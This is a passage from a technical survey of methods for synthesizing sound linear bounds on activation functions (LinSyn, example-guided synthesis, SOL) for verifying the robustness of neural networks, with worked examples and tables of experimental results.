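Both answers can be correct for the same formula, in which case the solver may return either one. This relaxation makes the problem decidable for every computable function, provided the variables range over bounded intervals. The proof uses a limit on how fast the function changes, which sampling alone does not provide. For a computable function on a bounded interval, a program can work out how close two inputs must be for their outputs to differ by less than δ/4. Evaluating the function on a grid that fine is then enough to answer the relaxed question.

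"Unsatisfiable" applies to the exact formula and means that the curve never rises above the line on the interval. "δ-satisfiable" means only that, at some point, the line either passes below the curve or clears it by no more than δ. This is also true of any sound line that touches the curve or comes within δ of it, so dReal may reject a sound bound. Such a rejection is harmless because LinSyn responds by moving the line another millionth.

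This is also why the margin includes $2\delta$. Once the line clears the curve by more than δ everywhere, the weakened formula has no solution, so a δ-complete solver must return "unsatisfiable". The same argument shows that LinSyn's loop always ends, however bad the first estimate was.

dReal does not evaluate a full grid. It uses interval constraint propagation, which computes a range for an expression from the ranges of its parts, discards regions that can't contain a solution, and splits the others. For LinSyn's query, dReal can discard a region when the lowest possible value of $v(x) - v_l$ there is above δ. Paulsen and Wang describe this test the wrong way round, as an upper bound that has to be less than δ. An upper bound below δ would show that every point in the region satisfies the weakened formula, which is the opposite of what they need.

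For example, the solver can check whether the line $0.2043x + 0.5271$ stays above the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$. Over the whole interval, the line ranges from 0.323 to 1.242 and the sigmoid from 0.269 to 0.971. From these ranges alone, the line could be as much as 0.648 below the curve, so the solver has to split the interval. On the rightmost quarter, $[2.375, 3.5]$, the line is at least 1.012 and the sigmoid at most 0.971, so the line is at least 0.04 above the curve and the solver can discard that quarter.

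Most of the work is near the touching point, where the gap between the line and the curve is little more than a millionth. Plain interval evaluation needs regions about five millionths wide there, and a few thousand regions for the whole interval. Raising the tolerance δ to $10^{-5}$ would widen the margin to $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and cut the number of regions to about a third. Paulsen and Wang accepted longer runs to get tighter lines, and they note that a larger δ might have shortened the runs.

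When dReal has discarded every region, the record of its splits is in effect a proof, because the regions cover the interval and each comes with a simple fact about the function's range that rules out a violation. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) turned such records into formal proofs and validated them with a separate checker. The method established many of the nonlinear inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, although the checker could not confirm all of dReal's "unsatisfiable" answers. LinSyn's algorithm uses only dReal's answer, not the proof, so its guarantee also assumes that the solver's floating-point arithmetic is correct.

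The solver limits which activation functions LinSyn can handle. Sampling and L-BFGS-B only need to evaluate $f$, but dReal needs a formula made of operations it supports. Paulsen and Wang found no activation function that dReal couldn't handle. To add a missing operation, a user would have to supply a rule for computing its range over an interval. That is much easier than writing a `Bound` class for auto_LiRPA, which has to return valid linear bounds.

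### Results on image classifiers

Paulsen and Wang wrote LinSyn in about 1,200 lines of Python and integrated it into auto_LiRPA, where its linear bounds replace the composed ones. Both versions of auto_LiRPA use the same back-substitution, so comparing them isolates the effect of the bounds.

They trained three convolutional networks on MNIST and three on CIFAR, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each set, one network used Swish, one GELU and one log-log. The MNIST networks have four layers and 2,608 neurons that need bounds (1,568 + 784 + 256). The CIFAR networks have five layers and 5,376 such neurons. A third set was made up of LSTMs trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The LSTMs have 384 neurons for each input word.

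GELU here means the tanh approximation. Paulsen and Wang give the correct formula for log-log, $1 - \exp(-\exp(x))$, in their list of tested functions, so the misprint elsewhere in their text probably did not affect the experiment.

For each network they drew 100 random test inputs and dropped the misclassified ones. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR. On SST-2, each number in the vector representing the first word could change by up to 0.04, and the other words stayed fixed. The table gives the share of the remaining inputs that each method certified and the analysis time in seconds.

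| Network | Composed bounds: certified | Time (s) | LinSyn: certified | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 0.34 | 15 | 0.76 | 796 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 | 359 | 0.72 | 814 |
| MNIST, log-log | 0.00 | 38 | 0.24 | 867 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 0.03 | 69 | 0.35 | 1,077 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0.00 | 1,217 | 0.31 | 1,163 |
| CIFAR, log-log | 0.59 | 98 | 0.69 | 717 |
| SST-2 LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 0.93 | 37 | 0.91 | 1,074 |
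| SST-2 LSTM, hard tanh | not supported | – | 0.64 | 2,300 |
| SST-2 LSTM, log-log | 0.16 | 1,072 | 0.82 | 2,859 |

LinSyn certified more inputs than composed bounds on all six image classifiers. The largest gain was for GELU on MNIST, where composed bounds certified almost nothing and LinSyn certified 72% of the inputs. Composition can lose the most precision on GELU, whose tanh form is the longest of the three formulas. LinSyn's ranges at the output neurons were also narrower in nearly all cases, often by a factor of two to five.

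Log-log differs in that its formula uses $x$ only once, so composition can't lose the dependency between repeated inputs, though it still has to bound an exponential nested inside another. The composed bounds certified 59% of the inputs on CIFAR, where LinSyn did only modestly better, but none on MNIST. This may be because the perturbation was eight times as large on MNIST, and wider pre-activation intervals make any stack of approximations looser. Paulsen and Wang did not vary the perturbation size on a fixed network, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

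LinSyn's failures are also hard to interpret. It left 76% of the MNIST log-log inputs uncertified, and Paulsen and Wang report no attacks on them. Some may have adversarial examples within the allowed range, and no sound bound could certify those inputs. Each figure in the table comes from a single trained network and at most 100 inputs, so a gap of 0.02 is about two inputs. The gains for Swish and GELU are far too large for that to matter.

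### Results on LSTMs

For the gate products of an LSTM, LinSyn fits planes to samples over a rectangle. With the usual sigmoid and tanh, it certified 91% of the inputs, compared with 93% for composed bounds, and took 29 times as long. Paulsen and Wang attribute the lack of improvement to the two factors being separate variables, so composing bounds loses no information about how they are related. This supports their explanation of the image results, which predicts that LinSyn should have no advantage here.

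With log-log in place of the sigmoid, the share was 0.16 with composed bounds and 0.82 with LinSyn. The factors are still separate variables in this network. The result probably differs from the sigmoid's because auto_LiRPA has a dedicated rule for the sigmoid but has to build log-log from exponentials before it can multiply. Hard tanh, $\min(1, \max(x, -1))$, could not be compared because auto_LiRPA did not support a general maximum.

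Paulsen and Wang also compared LinSyn with POPQORN, a verifier designed for LSTMs. POPQORN searches for its bounding planes by gradient descent, using procedures that experts designed specifically for the two kinds of product in the standard LSTM. On the sigmoid and tanh network, POPQORN certified 0.93 of the inputs in 1,517 seconds, and LinSyn certified 0.90 in 1,074 seconds. LinSyn's accuracy was therefore slightly lower on this network, although the summary at the start of the paper describes it as equal to or better than POPQORN's. The comparison with auto_LiRPA gives LinSyn's result as 0.91 instead of 0.90, for the same network and running time.

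A difference of about three inputs is weak evidence about which method is better, but the comparison does show that a general program came close to a specialized one on the kind of problem the specialized one was designed for. POPQORN's planes also come with a weaker guarantee in practice. Mohammadinejad and colleagues considered its method sound in theory but open to numerical error, and when they used POPQORN in their own experiments, they also checked its bounds with dReal.

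### The cost of solving at run time

Paulsen and Wang call LinSyn's speed comparable to that of composition. This is fair for GELU, where LinSyn took about twice as long on MNIST and slightly less time on CIFAR, but it overstates LinSyn's speed for Swish on MNIST, where LinSyn took 53 times as long.

The times in the table must be totals over all the test inputs. Each pair of lines takes under a hundredth of a second, so the 2,608 neurons of an MNIST network would take less than half a minute even one at a time, and the program handled up to six at once. The 796 seconds for Swish therefore come to roughly eight seconds per image.

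The two solvers take up most of that time. Every neuron needs an upper and a lower line, so an MNIST image requires 5,216 linear programs and at least as many dReal queries. The next image produces different pre-activation intervals, so LinSyn recomputes every bound from scratch, even though every neuron in the network uses the same activation function.

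## Bound formulas learned and verified in advance: example-guided synthesis, mid-2022

LinSyn's repeated solving is a cost that hand-derived bounds avoid. An expert proves a formula once, and the verifier then only has to insert $l$ and $u$. A few months after LinSyn, Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, set out to have a program produce such formulas. Its output is a function

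$$G(l, u) = (a_l, b_l, a_u, b_u)$$

that returns the slopes and offsets of both lines for any interval inside a fixed range, which was $[-10, 10]$ in their experiments.

LinSyn's solver only has to check a line for every $x$ in one given interval. A proof about $G$ must cover every interval as well:

$$a_l(l,u)\,x + b_l(l,u) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; a_u(l,u)\,x + b_u(l,u) \qquad \text{for all } l \le x \le u \text{ in the range.}$$

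The condition has three variables instead of one, and the slopes and offsets are nonlinear functions of two of them. But the program needs to prove the condition only once per activation function, before it processes any network. It also needs a method only for upper lines, because negating an upper line for $-f$ gives a lower line for $f$.

### Chords, tangents and a grid of boxes

A search over all possible functions of $l$ and $u$ would never end. Paulsen and Wang observed that earlier hand-derived bounds always used either a chord or a tangent, so they restricted the search to two templates. The chord template is

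$$a_u = \frac{f(u) - f(l)}{u - l}, \qquad b_u = f(l) - a_u\, l + \varepsilon ,$$

and the tangent template is

$$a_u = f'(t), \qquad b_u = f(t) - a_u\, t + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{where } t = g(l, u).$$

The only unknown in the chord template is the constant $\varepsilon$, an upward shift that makes the line sound. The tangent template also needs a function $g$ that picks the point where the tangent touches the curve.

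Neither template suits every interval. The best upper line for Swish on $[-1.5, 5.5]$ is the chord, but on $[3, 5]$ Swish is concave, so the chord lies below the curve and the upper line must be a tangent. The program therefore treats each interval as a point in a plane, with $l$ on one axis and $u$ on the other, and divides the plane into square boxes. The experiments used boxes of width 0.25, which gives 6,400 boxes for the range $[-10, 10]$. In nearly half of them $l$ is always greater than $u$, which leaves 3,240 that contain valid intervals.

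To choose a template for a box, the program samples intervals from it and tests points on each interval's chord. The box gets the chord template if, in more than half of the intervals, the program finds no point where the function rises above the chord. Otherwise, it gets the tangent template. A wrong choice makes the bound looser but not unsound, because $\varepsilon$ is computed afterward. The share of boxes that received the chord template ranged from 38% for AtanSq to 57% for GELU.

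### Learning where the tangent should touch

For each tangent box, the program first generates examples of good tangent points. It samples an interval and fits a line with a linear program like LinSyn's, without proving that the line is sound. A local optimizer then looks for a point $t$ where the curve has the same slope as the line. The program keeps the example only if the offset of the tangent at $t$ is within 0.01 of the fitted one. (The printed version of this test has a sign error, adding $f'(t)\,t$ where the offset of a tangent subtracts it.)

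The program then trains a linear regression, $t = c_1 l + c_2 u + c_3$, and a ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons to predict $t$ from $l$ and $u$. It keeps whichever has the smaller mean absolute error, so each tangent box has its own $g$.

Paulsen and Wang give two reasons for having the model predict a tangent point rather than the slope and offset directly. A tangent touches the curve by construction, but a line with predicted coefficients might not. The tangent point also depends almost linearly on $l$ and $u$, unlike the coefficients.

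A result that Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023) proved in *SOL* explains most of this linearity. Where a function is concave, its best upper line is the tangent at the midpoint of the interval, so $t = (l + u)/2$ exactly. The slope of that tangent is the function's derivative at the midpoint, which is usually not linear in $l$ and $u$. For the sigmoid on $[0, 2]$, $[0, 4]$ and $[0, 6]$, the best tangent points are 1, 2 and 3, but the slopes are 0.197, 0.105 and 0.045.

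Small errors in $t$ also do little harm where the function is concave. The best upper line for the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$ touches the curve at 1.25. If a model predicted 1.35 instead, the tangent would still be sound and only 0.0005 higher at the interval's midpoint. An error of 0.01 in a predicted offset would move the whole line by 0.01, which could make it unsound if the line moved in the wrong direction.

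When the best line has to pass through an endpoint of the interval, the touching point depends only on that endpoint, and the relationship is usually nonlinear. A linear regression can then be badly wrong, so the small network is available as an alternative.

### One proof per box

Neither model guarantees anything, so the program must bound its own mistakes. For each box it considers

$$\Delta(l, u, x) = f(x) - (a_u x + b_u),$$

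with $\varepsilon$ set to zero. This is how far the curve rises above the line at $x$. Any number at least as large as the maximum of $\Delta$ over the box is a safe value for $\varepsilon$.

Paulsen and Wang compute this number with IbexOpt, a global optimizer in the Ibex library that uses interval arithmetic and accounts for rounding errors. Like dReal, it splits regions and computes ranges over them, here in three variables. It also removes parts that violate $l \le x \le u$. According to the Ibex documentation, it returns valid lower and upper bounds on the optimum, to an accuracy the user can set. The upper bound on $\Delta$ is already proved, so the program uses it directly as the shift, without LinSyn's loop of estimates and dReal queries. If IbexOpt stops early, the shift is larger than necessary but still sound.

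The chord template's slope formula divides by $u - l$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero in a box that contains very short intervals. Interval arithmetic then gives an unbounded range for the slope, and IbexOpt would report an unbounded violation. Paulsen and Wang avoid this by requiring $u - l > 0.01$, so the proof doesn't cover shorter intervals, and they describe no rule for handling them. A simple rule would be to widen a short interval beyond 0.01 before calling $G$, because a line that is sound on an interval is also sound on every part of it.

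During verification, the program only has to find the right box, which it does by rounding $l$ down and $u$ up to the nearest multiples of 0.25 and using the pair as a dictionary key. For $[-1.6, 5.4]$, the key is $(-1.75, 5.5)$. The lookup takes the same time however many boxes there are, and evaluating the template takes a few more operations.

The method requires $f$ to be differentiable and to have a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast it can change. Paulsen and Wang write that this covers any practical activation function, since training by gradient descent needs both. This claim is too strong, because networks train well with ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. Hard tanh, which LinSyn could handle, has no derivative at two points.

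### Results and one-off cost

Paulsen and Wang again placed their bounds inside auto_LiRPA and compared them with composed bounds, using the same perturbation sizes as for LinSyn. Mish, LiSHT and AtanSq were new to the comparison. The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that each method certified, the total time in seconds, and the size of the synthesized method's output set divided by that of the composed bounds.

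| Network | Composed: certified | Time (s) | Learned formula: certified | Time (s) | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 0.34 | 15 | 0.74 | 195 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 | 359 | 0.70 | 289 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, Mish | 0.00 | 50 | 0.28 | 236 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 0.00 | 15 | 0.11 | 289 | 0.32 |
| MNIST, AtanSq | not supported | – | 0.16 | 233 | – |
| CIFAR, Swish | 0.03 | 69 | 0.35 | 300 | 0.42 |
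| CIFAR, GELU | 0.00 | 1,217 | 0.29 | 419 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 0.00 | 202 | 0.29 | 363 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR, LiSHT | 0.00 | 68 | 0.00 | 303 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR, AtanSq | not supported | – | 0.22 | 347 | – |

The composed results for Swish and GELU match those in the LinSyn paper exactly, including the running times, so the networks and images were almost certainly the same. On these four networks, the learned formulas certified at most 0.02 less than LinSyn and ran about three to four times as fast. Using one formula for many intervals therefore lost little tightness for Swish and GELU.

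It may have been much larger for Mish and LiSHT on MNIST, where the formulas certified only 28% and 11% of the images. Paulsen and Wang do not analyse these low shares, but Kern and colleagues certified most of the images in 2026 using tighter lines, which shows that most were robust.

Neither the synthesized bounds nor the composed ones certified anything for LiSHT on CIFAR, although the paper says that the synthesized bounds always solved more problems. The output ratio there is 0.09, the best in the table, so a much smaller output set doesn't help if the ranges of the class scores still overlap.

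The ratios are hard to interpret. Paulsen and Wang define them as ratios of volumes, and the output set has ten dimensions, one per class. If 0.59 is a ratio of ten-dimensional volumes, each class score's range shrank by only about 5%, which seems too little to raise the certified share from 0.34 to 0.74. They may have averaged the widths of the ranges instead.

They also warn against comparing running times directly with auto_LiRPA, which its developers had optimized for parallel computation. Even so, composition took longest on GELU and Mish, which have the longest formulas, while the learned formulas took between 195 and 289 seconds on every MNIST network. Once the program has built $G$, the length of the original formula affects the running time much less.

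Building $G$ takes far longer than using it. The next table gives the CPU time in seconds for each stage.

| Function | Choosing templates | Learning tangent points | Bounding violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 81 | 1,762 | 20,815 |
| GELU | 104 | 2,113 | 45,504 |
| Mish | 96 | 2,052 | 38,156 |
| LiSHT | 83 | 1,650 | 61,910 |
| AtanSq | 85 | 1,701 | 18,251 |

IbexOpt takes more than 90% of the time. The boxes are independent, so the work is easy to divide among processors. On the eight-core machine used in the experiments, the whole process would take about 42 minutes for AtanSq and a little over two hours for LiSHT.

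The learned formulas depend only on the activation function, so one synthesis serves every network that uses it. For Swish on MNIST, they saved about six seconds per image compared with LinSyn, while the synthesis took about 47 minutes on eight cores. If the two sets of times are comparable, the time saved exceeds the synthesis time after some 470 images. LinSyn would be quicker for a single small experiment.

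### Why some of the lines are loose

All the intervals in a box share one shift, and the interval that needs the largest shift determines its size. Kern and colleagues show the effect on Mish in a box where $l$ lies between −9 and −8 and $u$ between −1 and 0, for which the program uses a tangent template. In their first example, the tangent is nearly ideal for the given interval before it is shifted, but the shift needed elsewhere in the box lifts it well above the curve.

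The same box shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that $g$ always returned the midpoint of the interval. For $[-9, -1]$ this is the best choice, and the tangent at −5 and the best lower line enclose an area of about 1.01. For $[-8, 0]$, at the opposite corner of the box, the same rule gives the tangent at −4, which equals −0.288 at $x = 0$. Mish is 0 there, so the shift for the box has to be 0.288.

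Applying the shift to $[-9, -1]$, which needed none, raises the enclosed area from 1.01 to about 3.3. The horizontal line at zero is sound for every interval in this box and would enclose an area of only 1.28. The learned $g$ need not follow the midpoint rule, so the actual shift may differ.

The second example from Kern and colleagues uses the same box, but they attribute its looseness mainly to a poor tangent point and call the shift relatively small. Since the box and template are the same as in the first example, the shift must be too, so it can be small only relative to the error from the tangent point.

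The ideal tangent point is hard to learn in this region. With $l$ fixed at −8, it is −4.5 for $u = -1$ and about −4.3 for $u = -0.5$, but about −6.6 for $u = -0.1$. No linear regression can reproduce this rise and fall, and the small network would need enough examples close to $u = 0$ to learn it. In addition, training minimizes the average squared error in $t$, whereas the shift depends on the single worst violation, so a model with a lower average error can still need a larger shift.

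These examples may exaggerate the problem in the original experiments. Kern and colleagues show boxes one unit wide, as in the 2022 paper's illustration of the partition, but the 2022 paper reports a width of 0.25 for its experiments. Kern and colleagues do not explain the difference, although they refer to the released code when they give the range as $[-10, 10]$.

Box width matters a great deal. Under the midpoint rule, a box of width 0.25 around $[-9, -1]$ needs no shift, so the area stays at 1.01. Smaller boxes keep the violation near $u = 0$ from affecting intervals that end further left, though they don't remove it. Halving the width quadruples the number of boxes, but each should be easier for IbexOpt.

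The program has no template for intervals that extend beyond $[-10, 10]$, and the 2022 paper describes its fallback in two ways. The problem definition says that the program splits the function into elementary operations, while the description of the experiments says that it uses interval bounds from dReal, which would amount to two horizontal lines. Kern and colleagues also give both descriptions, with interval bounds in their main text and decomposition in their appendix.

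Both options give loose bounds. For Swish on $[-1.5, 12]$, the best pair of lines encloses an area of about 11, while composing the sigmoid and product rules gives about 96 and using two horizontal lines gives about 166. A loose bound on one neuron also widens the pre-activation intervals in the next layer and may push more of them out of range. A user can avoid this by synthesizing $G$ for a wider range in advance, but doubling the range at the same box width quadruples the number of boxes.

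## Near-optimal bounds from Lipschitz constants: SOL, 2023

LinSyn and the learned formulas both produce sound lines, but neither shows how much area a better line would save. Biktairov and Deshmukh made this measurable with a test that identifies the best line by its height at a single point. They also built SOL (sampling-based optimal linear bounding), a program that finds a line whose height at that point is as close to the best as the user asks, and proves the line sound without an SMT solver.

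### The midpoint test

As in LinSyn's fit, the area under a line $g$ is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint $c = (l + u)/2$:

$$\int_l^u g(x)\,dx \;=\; (u - l)\, g(c).$$

Two upper lines that cross at the midpoint $c$ enclose the same area whatever their slopes, so the best upper line is the sound one that is lowest at $c$.

The upper hull of $f$, written $\hat f$ here, determines how low that can be. It is the lowest concave curve on or above $f$ over the interval, and it looks like a string pulled tight over the graph from one endpoint to the other. A straight line counts as concave, so any line on or above $f$ is also on or above $\hat f$, and $g(c) \ge \hat f(c)$. Some line always reaches this limit, because at every interior point of a concave curve there is a line that touches the curve and stays on or above it everywhere else. A sound upper line is therefore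 optimal exactly when

$$g(c) = \hat f(c).$$

For lower lines, the lower hull takes the place of the upper one, and the best line is the highest at $c$.

This gives exact solutions in two cases. If $f$ is concave on the interval, it is its own upper hull, so the best upper line is the tangent at the midpoint. If $f$ is convex, its upper hull is the chord, so the chord is the best upper line. For lower lines, the chord is best when $f$ is concave and the midpoint tangent is best when $f$ is convex. Swish, for example, is concave on $[3, 5]$, so its best bounds there are the tangent at 4 and the chord, which enclose an area of 0.03. Softplus is convex everywhere, so its best bounds on any interval are the chord above and the midpoint tangent below.

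The test also explains the ReLU rule that Zhang and colleagues adopted in 2018. ReLU is convex, so its best lower line touches it at the midpoint. That line is $x$ if the midpoint is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the midpoint is zero, the line touches ReLU at its corner, and every slope between 0 and 1 gives the same area.

Parts of this were known. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, found the best upper line for S-shaped functions. They use the chord if it is sound. Otherwise they try the tangent at

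$$\frac{u^2 - l^2}{2(u - l)},$$

and if that isn't sound either, they move the touching point to the right until the tangent becomes sound. They leave the fraction as it is, but it simplifies to the midpoint. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, proved that the midpoint tangent is the tightest upper line for strictly concave functions. Biktairov and Deshmukh's test includes both results and assumes nothing about where the function bends. Henriksen and Lomuscio's definition of S-shaped requires the slope to be symmetric about zero, which already excludes log-log.

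### The best lines for sigmoid and Swish

For the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$, the tangent at the midpoint, 1.25, is $0.1731x + 0.5609$. Henriksen and Lomuscio showed that a tangent on the concave side of an S-shaped curve is a sound upper bound if it is not below the curve at the left endpoint. At −1 the tangent is at 0.388 and the sigmoid is at 0.269, so the tangent is sound. It is also optimal, because it touches the curve at the midpoint and no sound upper bound can be lower there.

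The best upper line has a height of 0.7773 at the midpoint, compared with 0.7825 for the shifted line that LinSyn's method produces from four samples. The best lower line is the chord, $0.1559x + 0.4249$, and the area between the two best lines is about 0.71.

On the interval $[-1.5, 5.5]$, Swish is convex up to $x = 2.40$ and concave beyond it. Its upper hull is the chord $0.822x + 0.959$, whose height at the interval's midpoint, $x = 2$, is 2.602.

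The lower line is less obvious. Swish is convex at the midpoint, but the tangent there is not sound, because it rises to 5.58 at the right endpoint, where Swish is only 5.48. The lower hull follows the curve as far as $x \approx 1.66$ and then runs straight to the right endpoint. The midpoint lies under this straight part, so the best lower line is its extension,

$$1.063x - 0.370 .$$

At the midpoint this line is at 1.756, just 0.005 below the curve. The area between the two optimal lines is $7 \times (2.602 - 1.756)$, or about 5.9.

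The composed pair encloses an area of 23.8, and all of the excess comes from its lower line, which has the value −0.794 at the midpoint. Even the optimal lower line is 1.69 below the curve at $x = -1.5$, because any lower line closer to the curve there would add more area further right than it removed.

### From samples to a sound line

SOL needs only function values and a limit on how fast the function can change, whereas both earlier examples relied on knowing where the function bends. It divides the interval into cells and evaluates $f$ at the centre of each. It then finds the line with the lowest value at $c$ that stays on or above every sampled point.

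LinSyn solves this same discrete problem, a linear program, to fit its bounds. In approximation theory, Lewis (1970) had already used linear programming in *Computation of best one-sided L1 approximation* to find the approximation that stays on one side of a function with the least area between them, and proved that the results converge to the best such approximation. Convergence alone isn't enough for a verifier, because it has to stop after finitely many samples with a line that is already sound.

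For functions of one variable, SOL solves the discrete problem by bisection on the line's height $h$ at the midpoint $c$. For a given $h$, each sample to the right of $c$ sets a minimum slope, and each sample to the left sets a maximum. If the largest minimum is no greater than the smallest maximum, some line works and SOL tries a lower $h$. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

The resulting line may still cross the curve between samples. The curve is never steeper than its Lipschitz constant $L$. The line normally passes through two sampled points on the graph, so it cannot be steeper than $L$ either. The gap between line and curve therefore shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit. In a cell that extends a distance δ on each side of its centre $x_i$, the line is sound throughout if

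$$g(x_i) - f(x_i) \;\ge\; 2L\delta .$$

SOL compares the actual gap in every cell with this required gap. Let η be the largest shortfall. Raising the line by η gives every cell at least the required gap, so the raised line is sound on the whole interval. The proof is a finite list of comparisons and assumes only that $L$ is an upper limit.

The same numbers show how good the line is. Before the shift, the line met the constraints at the samples and nowhere else. Removing constraints can only lower the minimum, so its height at $c$ is at most the optimal height. After the shift the line is sound, so its height is at least the optimal one:

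$$g(c) \;\le\; \hat f(c) \;\le\; g(c) + \eta .$$

The raised line thus encloses at most $\eta\,(u - l)$ more area than the best line. The user chooses a tolerance ε for this excess, and SOL proceeds as follows:

1. It solves the discrete problem for the current cells.
2. It computes the shortfall in each cell.
3. It halves every cell whose shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon/(u - l)$ and returns to step 1.
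4. When no such cell remains, it raises the line by $\varepsilon/(u - l)$ and returns it.

Unlike LinSyn, SOL refits the line after every round of splitting, so the slope improves too. The loop must end because a cell's shortfall cannot be too large once $\delta \le \varepsilon / (2L(u - l))$.

### How the derivative reduces the number of cells

The required gap $2L\delta$ is hard to meet where the line touches the curve, since the actual gap there is zero. For the sigmoid ($L = 1/4$) with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ on $[-1, 3.5]$, a cell at the touching point may extend only 0.0000044 on each side of its centre. A uniform grid that fine has about half a million cells. Biktairov and Deshmukh describe a uniform-grid version of SOL but found it too slow in practice.

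Splitting only where necessary helps, but a second limit helps much more. Suppose the derivative of $f$ changes by at most $L_2$ per unit of $x$, and let $a$ be the slope of the line. The required gap then becomes

$$\Delta \;=\; \min\!\left(2L\delta,\;\; |f'(x_i) - a|\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} L_2\,\delta^2\right).$$

In the second expression, the first term measures how quickly the line and the curve approach each other at the centre, and the second accounts for the curve bending inside the cell. Near the touching point, the two slopes are nearly equal, so the required gap is tiny.

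For the sigmoid, $L_2$ is about 0.0962. At $x = 1.5$, the optimal upper line is 0.0030 above the curve. A cell centred there may extend 0.006 to each side under the simple rule and about 0.10 under the sharper rule.

Running the algorithm on this interval, starting from a grid of four equal cells, shows how fast the bracket narrows. The optimal height is 0.7773.

| Round | Cells | Height at midpoint before shift | Shift needed | Height after shift |
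|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.7625 | 0.0445 | 0.8070 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.7735 | 0.0113 | 0.7849 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.7764 | 0.0028 | 0.7792 |

Each round halves the two cells beside the touching point, while all the other cells pass, and reduces the shift to about a quarter of its previous size. By the third round, the line is better than the shifted four-sample fit. Reaching $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ takes nine rounds and 20 cells, whereas plain interval evaluation, which ignores derivatives, needs a few thousand regions.

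The running time generally depends on how much of the curve the line touches. In the worst case, a function of one variable needs a number of cells proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If each round adds only one cell and takes time proportional to the number of cells, the total time grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Biktairov and Deshmukh give a worst-case time of $O(\varepsilon^{-2d})$ for $d$ variables.

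Most lines touch the curve at only one or two points. As in the sigmoid example, the cells can then grow in proportion to their distance from the touching point, so a logarithmic number of cells is enough to check a line. Biktairov and Deshmukh therefore expected a typical running time of $O(\log^\beta(1/\varepsilon))$ for some $\beta \ge 1$. They relied on experiments, not a proof, to show that the splitting finds such an arrangement quickly.

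A straight line is among the hardest functions for SOL. The best bound touches the line everywhere, so SOL has to shrink every cell to the minimum size. GELU is almost straight on $[4, 9]$. With one value of $L_2$ for the whole function and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, SOL would need a thousand cells or more there, which is slow but manageable.

### Speed and tightness on random intervals

Biktairov and Deshmukh first looked for the fastest way to solve the discrete problem. For each of GELU, log-log and Swish, they generated 2,000 problems with 500 random samples each, on intervals with endpoints between −2 and 2. They chose 500 because SOL typically ends with that many samples when it certifies networks, which is far more than the 20 cells in the sigmoid example but far fewer than in a uniform grid.

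The SOL paper compares the general solvers Gurobi and SciPy with its own implementations of bisection and Megiddo's algorithm, which solves linear programs with a fixed number of variables in time proportional to the number of constraints. Bisection was clearly the fastest at every tolerance. The running times of Gurobi and SciPy barely changed with the tolerance, possibly because setting up each problem took most of the time. LinSyn uses Gurobi for its fit, so some of SOL's speed advantage may come just from replacing Gurobi.

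Next they compared complete runs of SOL and LinSyn on 1,000 random intervals per function, with endpoints between −3 and 3. On average, SOL was faster and closer to the optimum for every ε from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, its average distance from the optimal area was a tenth of LinSyn's, and it took a third of the time. They estimated the optimum by shifting SOL's most accurate line down to get a lower limit, so the comparison doesn't require the exact hull.

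SOL's running time grew roughly as the square of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as expected in typical cases. But the range of endpoints left out the long, nearly straight stretches of Swish and GELU, where SOL should be slowest.

### Results on image classifiers

Biktairov and Deshmukh then put SOL inside auto_LiRPA and followed Paulsen and Wang's protocol for the six image classifiers. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each method certified and, in brackets, the running time in seconds.

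| Network | Composed | LinSyn | SOL, ε = 10⁻³ | SOL, ε = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 (230) | 0.72 (430) | 0.73 (100) | 0.73 (310) |
| MNIST, log-log | 0.00 (23) | 0.23 (450) | 0.23 (96) | 0.24 (300) |
| MNIST, Swish | 0.34 (9) | 0.76 (410) | 0.76 (100) | 0.76 (290) |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0.00 (700) | 0.31 (580) | 0.31 (150) | 0.31 (400) |
| CIFAR, log-log | 0.59 (50) | 0.69 (360) | 0.69 (87) | 0.69 (160) |
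| CIFAR, Swish | 0.03 (35) | 0.35 (550) | 0.37 (150) | 0.37 (340) |

At the loosest tolerance, SOL took about a quarter of LinSyn's time on every network. It was faster than composition on both GELU networks but still eleven times slower for Swish on MNIST.

The gain in certified images was negligible. Kern and colleagues list the same results as counts, which show that SOL certified at most one more image than LinSyn: 73 against 72 for GELU on MNIST, 24 against 23 for log-log on MNIST, and 24 against 23 for Swish on CIFAR. SOL's high share of 0.69 for log-log on CIFAR corresponds to 27 certified images, which means that the network classified only 39 of the 100 correctly.

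The experiment did not include the learned formulas. Biktairov and Deshmukh name auto_LiRPA and LinSyn as the only existing methods for arbitrary functions, although the example-guided method that produces these formulas had appeared the year before. The formulas had been faster than LinSyn by a similar factor, but SOL needs no preparation and is not limited to a fixed range of intervals.

They also tried larger perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255 on CIFAR, but every method certified too few images for a useful comparison.

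### When smaller areas stop helping

Tightening ε from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ roughly doubled or tripled SOL's running time, but it added only one certified image across the six networks and narrowed the ranges of the class scores by a fraction of 1%. Replacing composed bounds with either LinSyn or SOL had made those ranges two to five times narrower. For these networks, LinSyn's lines were therefore already close enough to the smallest area that better fitting brought almost no improvement.

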